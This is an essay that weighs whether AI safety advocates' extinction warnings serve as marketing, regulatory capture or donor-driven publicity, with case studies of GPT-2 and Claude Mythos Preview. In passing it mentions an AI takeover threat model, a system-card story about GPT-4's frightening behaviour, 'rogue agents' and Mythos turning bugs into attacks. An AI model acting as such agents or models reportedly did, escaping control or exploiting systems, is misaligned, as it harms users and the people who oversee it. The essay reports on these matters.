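# Are AI safety advocates publicists? Advocacy organisations and public attention to existential risk

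## What does it mean to call AI safety advocates publicists?

AI safety advocates try to persuade the public or governments to act on severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They differ from other critics of the technology in their concern with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For years they discussed this risk mostly among themselves, in research circles around San Francisco Bay and on web forums. By the autumn of 2026 they were testifying at public hearings and briefing members of Congress, and critics on the left and the right were asking whether the warnings were really publicity, and for whom.

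In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, reduces the claim behind warnings of existential risk to a few premises. People can build a machine that far exceeds humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and they may do so before long. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, the machine may pursue other goals at the expense of human welfare. Companies that keep building more capable systems without solving that problem therefore risk a conflict that could end humanity.

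Advocates differ on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council a month later that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, in which he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

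### Who the advocates are

The phrase "AI safety advocates" groups together people with different jobs and employers. Technical researchers work on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many never campaign, and some who do speak out, like Hubinger, work for a company they warn about.

Campaign organisations exist to persuade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares now heads, wants an international response that would halt or strictly regulate AI development. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes MIRI's statement that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us". The Future of Life Institute published the best-known appeal, a March 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow,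 Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) counts more than 30,000 signatories. Street protests draw far fewer people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout at a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's office between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

Some executives of frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable models, have also warned about the technology they sell. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Employees who resign in protest, such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, are in nearly the opposite position. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander's defence of the warnings on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

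Finally, funders mostly stay out of the news themselves. The one mentioned most often is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and whose donors fund much AI safety work. Some people belong to several of these groups. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter, promised $10 million to safety research after an early conference, and runs his own laboratory.

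The people in these groups also want different things. A reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) met a couple of dozen of them in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A protest organiser wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. A researcher at a software company thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. A third guest wanted heavy regulation and legal liability, and compared AI companies to keepers of dangerous animals.

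### Publicists and their clients

A publicist works to win attention for a person, product or cause, whether or not the message is true. Some advocates literally employ publicists. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), in which the conservative outlet RedState summarises reporting by Pirate Wires, names a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, that represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI.

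Most people who use the word mean, more loosely, that the advocate does a publicist's work for somebody, perhaps without knowing it. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus uses it this way. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that "doomers" who were nominally independent of the big companies gave them "essentially free publicity" by proclaiming that the companies' language models would soon change the world. On this account, the companies benefit from the publicity without being the advocates' clients. Five versions of the charge are in circulation, and it helps to ask who the client is supposed to be in each.

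The marketing charge is that extinction warnings promote AI companies by making their products look powerful. The client is the company, which gains customers, investors and recruits. Bristow and colleagues argue that the talk makes a firm's technology seem sophisticated and its jobs important, and that it helps the firm raise capital by supporting the belief that AI will be extremely powerful. Both critics of the industry and competitors often make this charge. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported Altman's accusation about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic presented as able to bypass sophisticated security. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had his own reason to play the model down. Zeteo, writing from the left, tied forecasts of apocalypse to the share listings that investors expect from the AI labs. If the charge is right,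 companies should encourage their staff to talk about extinction, and experts with nothing to sell should be calmer than those with shares. It also matters what the executives were saying about extinction before they had companies.

On the regulatory-capture charge, the warnings again serve the leading AI companies, this time by helping to obtain rules that protect them from competitors, because a large firm can afford an expensive approval process and a start-up cannot. Technology investors and officials favour this version. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was also the White House's AI "czar" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state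 laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei rejected the accusation within days (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The useful evidence is in draft bills and lobbying records, which can show what rules a company asks for, who would have to pay for them, and whether it accepts rules that would slow its own work.

The self-promotion charge is that advocates act as their own publicists, warning of danger because alarm brings them money, jobs and standing. Journalists and commentators tend to level it at individuals. In 2023 New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observed that a cynic might see Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as keeping their names in the press and polishing an image as futurist gurus. The article added that both men might believe what they said. Both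 what advocates gave up and what they received are relevant to the charge. One guest at the San Francisco picnic had turned down an Amazon salary of nearly $200,000 for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. This is a single anecdote, and it is evidence only against greed, since a person can take a pay cut and still gain standing.

The donor-network charge is that a few connected funders produce what looks like broad, independent concern. In this account, the funders are the clients, and they are buying influence over policy. Partisan outlets state the charge most bluntly. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* describes a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory" that pays for both think tanks and journalism, and it adds a financial motive by describing Moskovitz as a major shareholder in Anthropic. The Dossier is hostile to its subject throughout, and its facts need checking elsewhere.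 But the worry is older than this coverage and is not confined to partisan outlets. Bristow and colleagues record complaints from AI ethics scholars about conflicts of interest among policy advisers. Grant records can show who paid whom, but not whether the money produced the opinions, since a donor may look for people who already agree. Testing that would require knowing what the recipients thought before the grant, and whether people outside the network have reached the same view independently.

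The charge that attention to extinction distracts from the harms AI does now usually comes from AI ethics scholars, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote of the 2023 letter, in remarks that Techdirt reproduced, that such risks had been "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". In this version the industry is the client, and it gains lighter regulation of the products it already sells. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes this argument in a piece for AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on present harms. He thinks chief executives are unlikely to have made a secret agreement, and more probably saw that the story worked and pushed ahead. The charge can also be made without a client, since sincere people may crowd out a subject by accident.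 Either way, it depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström points out that interest in extinction could instead raise interest in AI's effects generally, including those that ethics scholars study, and he treats this as an empirical question.

The five charges do not form a single case, because some of them conflict. In August 2026, Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a federal agency to test every model before release. Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their long queues. Kayser-Bril, by contrast, claims the companies use the same fears to escape regulation under the European Union's AI Act. The Dossier calls the movement a "degrowth" ideology, while Zeteo suspects it of inflating a bubble. Different companies may want different things, and a single warning can serve several interests. But evidence for one charge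 is often evidence against another, so a critic who makes all five needs to explain how they fit together.

### Seeking publicity and being wrong

Some AI safety advocates openly seek publicity. In July 2026, nearly 60 content creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, with MIRI paying part of the cost. The organisers wanted to draw attention to AI safety, and each resident had to post a short video by 11:59 pm every day or leave, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. (Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, trains and funds journalists who cover AI, so the magazine is not an outsider to this field.)

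The claim that AI safety advocates' warnings are false or inflated needs its own support, though critics often infer it from the claim that the advocates are publicists. A company that makes smoke alarms might advertise that house fires kill people in their sleep. The company wants attention, profits from fear and may employ a publicist, but the warning is still true. This example doesn't show that warnings about AI are true. Anyone can look up the fire statistics, whereas there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes, which is probably why the argument so often turns to the character of the messenger.

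Calling the risks inflated is also different from calling them false. In May 2025, Sacks said that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but he objected that people were hyping them beyond the evidence. His remarks are reprinted in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site friendly to him. This is a dispute about probability and timing, and a desire for publicity could more easily lead someone to distort those estimates than to invent a danger.

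Several critics already separate these questions. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* accepted in 2023 that the advocates might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but complained that others were exploiting them. According to Bristow and colleagues, some AI ethics scholars want the safety side to admit that extinction talk benefits technology companies whether or not the concern is valid. New Lines Magazine described the obsessive web forum where Yudkowsky's ideas developed and recommended scepticism, but wrote that this background "does not make them wrong".

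### Agenda-setting, salience and framing

Publicity affects what people pay attention to, whatever its motive, and communication researchers have studied this effect for half a century. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think are important, rather than what they think about them. The classic test is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by McCombs and Shaw. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 randomly selected registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks they collected news from nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town, and sorted both the voters' answers and the news into 15 categories. The voters' ranking of the main issues correlated with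 the emphasis in major news items at +.967 and in minor items at +.979 (a perfect match would be +1). These correlations are very high, but the tables list only five main issues, and the study compared the voters as a group with the news as a whole, not each voter with what he or she had read. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but thought it the most likely explanation because few voters could follow a national campaign except through the media.

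An issue's salience is how important people think it is relative to other issues, and it can stay low even when most people agree there is a problem. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from Zvi's newsletter, which is sympathetic to AI safety, relays figures from the pollster David Shor. He found in autumn 2026 that 64 per cent of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that they ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues. A campaign could therefore succeed by moving AI up that list, without changing anyone's mind about the risk.

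Framing concerns how a message presents an issue once people are looking at it. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, which picked out civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200, 72 per cent of subjects chose it over a gamble; when told that 400 would die, 22 per cent chose the identical programme. Coxon's phrase about AI companies "gambling with our lives" contains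 most of the elements Entman lists, since it identifies a danger, names who is causing it and passes judgement on them. An ethics scholar looking at the same companies might select biased hiring software and propose anti-discrimination law. Both descriptions could be accurate, though each leaves out most of what the other contains. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers have adopted it, since they bring beliefs of their own.

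## Are extinction warnings marketing for AI companies?

The simplest version of the marketing charge, that AI executives invented the idea that AI could cause human extinction in order to sell their products, is false because the idea is older than their companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, brought the argument to a wide readership. Among the companies whose leaders have warned about extinction, DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

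Katja Grace's *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* gives a first-hand account of the years in between. Grace worked at MIRI and co-founded AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, so she belongs to the movement she describes. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why worrying about AI was a good way to spend a life. The next year she went to stay with people who shared his worry, found about twenty of them in the South Bay, and argued with them at length because she was not convinced. At an effective altruist weekend in 2013, speakers debated whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause, and extinction risk gained the most support from the audience. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. Her memories may be selective, but the 2013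 event and the survey are easy to check, and both took place years before AI companies had chatbots to sell.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar argument about Musk, whose $10 million donation came two years before critics first accused him of raising the alarm to win the AI race. The gift shows that he was worried before the accusation, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since he co-founded OpenAI the same year.

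One reader who replied to Grace's post agreed that nobody had invented the idea for hype, but asked whether companies were using it for hype and answered, "I can't immediately say no!"

A stronger version of the charge is that advocates helped create the companies. Yudkowsky's institute set out to build advanced AI sooner, and turned to the dangers later. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Musk presented OpenAI as a way to reduce that threat, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, hoping to make it safer. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was being reckless. In a 2023 Twitter post, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that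 rivals humans in all areas), helping DeepMind find money, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's tribute should not be taken entirely at face value, because Yudkowsky wanted the work to stop and it suited Altman to claim him as an inspiration. But people who believed that a machine could end humanity also believed that somebody would build it, and some of them decided it would be better if they did. The advocates publicised the prospect of superintelligence, and some of the people they reached were more interested in building it than in preventing it. How much difference this made is unclear, because cheaper computing and better learning methods would probably have drawn investors anyway.

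### How a warning could sell a product

"Doomsaying is great marketing," Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023, soon after several AI executives had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In his account, the warnings work as marketing because people infer that a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful. Businesses and agencies that draw this inference worry less about dying than about falling behind whoever adopts the technology first, so they buy it. Politicians may likewise worry about falling behind China and hesitate to regulate. Investors want a share in anything so powerful. The company that gives the warning can also present itself as the safe owner of the machine. Bristow and colleagues summarise the message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you".

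This account does not require anyone to be lying. Calo knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends, and thought most of them were genuinely worried.

Each step is plausible, but none is automatic. A customer who thinks a product might escape its owner's control could decide to buy a weaker one, and an investor could conclude that the government will ban the product. Calo argues from incentives and gives no figures on sales or investment. A salesman can also create the fear of falling behind without mentioning extinction, by telling a firm that its rivals are about to become more productive.

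Executives seem to have noticed that warnings about job losses are a much better sales message than warnings about extinction. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" but observes that the pitch has changed. In 2023 Altman was saying "We face existential risk". By April 2026 she found that kind of talk passé, and he and his peers were describing AI as a killer of jobs. An employer who hears that software can replace staff can expect lower wage bills, but it is harder to see how extinction would benefit a buyer.

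Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that AI companies volunteer frightening stories about their models because these are better than any advertising they could buy. When companies release a model, they often publish a "system card" describing its training, failures and safety problems. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a frightening story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and interventions humans had used to help the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is among the people who have spread such stories.

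An omission of this kind is stronger evidence than an argument about incentives, because a reader can compare the card with what the testers did. But it is only one example, and such cards also contain admissions that no advertiser would choose to print. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish reports on their new models, so a company's decision to publish one now reveals less about its motives.

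Critics have looked for the same tactic in older industries. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute connects it with "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a 1970s phrase that the computer designer Gene Amdahl used to describe how IBM's sales staff frightened customers away from his machines. But IBM was spreading fear of a competitor's product, and Kayser-Bril presents fear of one's own product as something new. He recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research into the harm from smoking. The nuclear industry consistently played down the danger from its reactors. Kayser-Bril takes the contrast as a sign of the AI industry's cunning. But if generations of executives with dangerous products all chose to minimise the danger, it is more likely that frightening people about a product rarely helps to sell it.

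### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. He has since discussed AI doom in these terms on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, shows how criti-hype can cause harm. Some companies sell software that supposedly reads people's emotions. A campaigner who warns that this software will allow mass emotional manipulation accepts the companies' claim that it works. A rule based on that fear could still let employers use the software on job applicants, and could even persuade them that it was worth buying. According to the paper, campaigners for a ban in the EU's AI Act did better once they shifted their argument from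 mass manipulation to the harm the software was already doing.

The example is convincing because the software does not work. If a product can do what its makers claim, a critic who repeats the claim is right, even if the makers enjoy hearing it. Calling extinction warnings criti-hype therefore assumes that AI companies are overstating what their systems can do, or will be able to do, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

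The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, does make the assumption openly. She regards language models as machines for synthesising text and the safety movement's dangers as imaginary. Her occasion was an open letter in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others promised to build AI for a better future. She found the rhetoric of "doomers" and "boosters" nearly indistinguishable, and pointed out that some signatories had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. (Bender has something to sell too, a book called *The AI Con*.)

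Much of her essay criticises a TIME article about a report for the US government that warned of an "extinction-level threat". She complained that TIME relied on the leading laboratories, which she saw as selling the hype, for the forecast that AGI might arrive within five years. She also noticed that the report's example of a danger threshold was just above the computing power used for the models then on the market, so it would not have affected existing products.

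The complaint about TIME's sources is fair. Yet the same report recommended that Congress ban training models above a certain amount of computing power, that companies obtain permission before deploying many others, and that publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) might carry a prison sentence. These proposals could ban AI companies' next models, which would be an odd thing to ask for in an advertisement for those companies. Bender also thought it an imaginative leap to suppose that language models could help attackers much more than a web search or a library, though testers can now measure this for hacking.

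### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company could also profit from fear by using it to get the rules it wants. The usual theoretical basis for this charge of regulatory capture is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and hoped to teach regulators how wasteful their rules were. To his surprise, many regulators already understood economics, and some of the companies that had to follow the costly rules were afraid he would succeed in abolishing those rules.

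Yandle illustrated this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws shut their competitors for a day. Regulators were content because a closing rule is easy to administer. He argued that industries generally want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses, and that a well-designed rule can do this while the public believes it serves only the common good.

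In the AI version, the advocates are the Baptists and the leading laboratories are the bootleggers. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* applied the idea to Altman's 2023 proposal at the White House that the government license those it trusts to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat". His company was smaller than OpenAI and released its models openly, so he had reason to fear a barrier to competitors, but he may also have been well placed to notice one.

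The Baptists in Yandle's theory are sincere, and the theory holds whether or not drink is harmful. So even proof of regulatory capture would not settle whether the advocates were sincere or right. The alliance between Baptists and bootleggers also lasts only as long as both want the same law. Baptists who asked the police to arrest the bootleggers would soon lose the bootleggers' support, and MIRI's call for a halt to AI development similarly targets the AI companies.

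In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which spared start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought the bill, though it should have appealed to them if they wanted rules that only they could afford. The governor vetoed it. Calo noted that Altman had already warned the EU that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. OpenAI in those years looks less like a bootlegger than an ordinary company that praised regulation in general but resisted specific rules.

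Anthropic is harder to classify. It asked for amendments to the California bill, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and has since given money to political groups that favour AI rules. A company might do this because it feared the technology, or because it already ran the required safety tests and could comply more cheaply than its rivals.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

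OpenAI was the first laboratory to face the marketing charge over a particular model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It did not give extinction as a reason. OpenAI released a much smaller version and described the decision as an experiment. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model.

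Many newspaper headlines were less careful and said the model was too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?*, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they all waited until the same day to publish. This is a normal way to announce research, but the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had received early access while no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. He concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative reaction from academics in the field, some of whom saw no reason to withhold the model except to generate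 media hype.

OpenAI's representatives later said that they were concerned about text generators in general, and that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for mixing the general concern with the subject of GPT-2 in one email to journalists, whether or not it meant to mislead them.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By August it had published one half the size of the full model, and *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell had shown people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. In one group, 72 per cent judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Automatic detectors were right only about 90 to 95 per cent of the time, which was not reliable enough for large-scale use. So the model could do roughly what OpenAI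 had feared. But OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies, and it had found no attempts at malicious use. It released the full model in November.

Researchers disagreed about what the delay had achieved. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belongs, called the delay a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model as a recent graduate, thought it had mainly slowed work on defences, since a large language model was the best tool for spotting its own output. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had copied the staged approach for its own model, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

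The evidence for a commercial motive is mostly timing. In February 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing on sale. In March it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity surely did not hurt OpenAI's fundraising, but a firm that wanted only publicity would not have needed to pay for months of research into misuse or to release the full GPT-2 model for free at the end.

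Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has since offered a more useful criticism. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he concludes that forecasters like him have "a poor record" of judging when harms will arrive, on what scale and how severe they will be. By then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. Sincere people got the timing wrong, which can look the same as hype from outside. Three signatories of the original announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, went on to co-found Anthropic.

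### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later their new company, Anthropic, did something similar with a much more capable model. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. The danger was again misuse, this time by hackers. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a limited group of organisations, and Neowin listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the reported testers.

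Altman made his complaint about "fear-based marketing" on a podcast later that month. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million to customers he chooses. He also suggested that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear was the most effective way to justify this. But he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. His account includes every part of the mechanism Calo described, ending with the safe owner, though he runs a company that wanted the same customers.

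Whether the fear was inflated depends first on whether the model could do what Anthropic claimed, and some headline results deserve caution. In one test, Anthropic gave its models a copy of Firefox's code without several of the browser's usual defences. Mythos turned bugs into a complete attack 72 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed, and without those two the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent. An outside analysis also found that much smaller, freely available models could detect many of the same vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. But Anthropic reported the 4.4 per cent figure itself, which counts somewhat against the idea that its documents were only advertising.

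Outside testers did find that Mythos was a real advance. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities by the length of the tasks models can complete, evaluated an early version in March 2026. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that Mythos succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers its estimates unreliable beyond 16 hours, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the tasks are not specifically about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does test hacking, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) showed progress ahead of the trend since 2024.

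So Altman was probably wrong if he meant that the fear had little basis, but he may still have been right about the marketing. Anthropic gained worldwide attention and worked closely with some of the world's largest companies, shortly before investors expected it to sell shares to the public. But it also gave up whatever revenue a general release would have brought. Its annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, so it could more easily afford the loss but also had less need of a publicity stunt. Some critics suspected that the model wasn't ready for general release, in which case the delay cost Anthropic little.

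### What marketing and sincerity each predict

Motives are hard to observe, but the two explanations predict different behaviour from companies. The table compares four of these predictions with what companies have done.

| Conduct | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Most companies that profit from AI warn, because all of them want to look powerful | Warnings vary with what each leader believes | Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI have warned of extinction; those of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have mostly dismissed it |
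| Binding rules | Companies welcome regulation in general and oppose rules that cost them money | Companies accept rules that slow them down | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 bill; Anthropic gave it qualified support; Musk backed it |
| Staff speech | Companies encourage talk of danger but restrict criticism of themselves | Companies allow both | OpenAI asked departing staff not to disparage it, then dropped the demand; Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent while working at Anthropic |
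| Delayed products | Companies delay when it is cheap or attracts attention | Companies delay even when it is expensive and goes unnoticed | OpenAI had no product to lose when it withheld GPT-2; Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos but gained publicity |

The first row contains the best-known rebuttal of the marketing charge. If talk of extinction sold AI, the richest technology companies should have taken it up. Instead, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon described them as overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, has perhaps gained more than any other company from the belief that AI will be powerful, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the technology to a microwave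 oven. Zuckerberg seems to have thought that the warnings were bad for business. *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, describes how Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone them down, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

Those who see the warnings as marketing can reply that these companies were already rich and had other products to protect, while a young laboratory with little revenue needed a dramatic story. This narrower claim is reasonable and fits OpenAI in its early years, but it fits France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek poorly, since they also depend on developing new models and do not warn of extinction.

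The strongest evidence for the charge is Altman's record. In June 2015, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was still talking about existential risk in 2023. That November, he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* mentions no risk worse than upheaval in the labour market. If the charge is right, he used the danger to attract idealistic staff and donors to a non-profit, then stopped mentioning it once OpenAI was close to making money and his listeners were legislators who might act on it. OpenAI's opposition to the California bill in 2024 is consistent with this account, as is Musk's decision to sign the letter asking for a pause in March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI.

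But Altman toned down his warnings just as he began to raise far larger sums than before. If fear attracted investors, he would have had reason to warn more. Dario Amodei likewise published a long and mostly hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors. Both men seem to have judged that investors preferred optimism. But Amodei continued to warn, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years.

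By September 2026, AI companies had more to lose from public discussion of extinction risk. Axios said they were in "full panic" over public hostility to AI even before Jacob Coxon resigned, and that politicians of both parties were calling for new rules within days of his resignation. A warning that leads to regulation is poor marketing, though executives in 2023 may not have foreseen this.

Some experts with nothing to sell are at least as worried as the executives. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the two most-cited AI researchers alive. Bengio never joined a large technology company, and he has become one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has spoken out since. Executives could still be exploiting a fear that others hold honestly, but the companies' need for customers cannot easily explain the fear as a whole.

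Some of the evidence is consistent with both sincere fear and marketing. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely than others both to start an AI company and to fear the result, so either explanation would lead us to expect founders who warn about AI while building it. A company could ask for licensing rules to keep out competitors, or because it thinks only careful companies should build AI. It could restrict a dangerous model to trusted customers to prevent harm, or to make the model seem exclusive. Cases where safety and profit conflict are more informative, such as a company's response to a law that would bind it, or a delay that the public never hears about. Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI on such laws, but undisclosed delays are hard for outsiders to check.

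## Who pays for existential-risk advocacy, and what does the money buy?

If AI companies are not the advocates' clients, the advocates' donors might be. Most of the philanthropic money for work on existential risk from AI comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Three of the main channels are Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together they fund research, training, campaigns and policy staff.

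### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, led by Alexander Berger since 2023, is by far the largest of the three. It has directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Its spending on AI has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into a field and setting up organisations for them to work in). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone.

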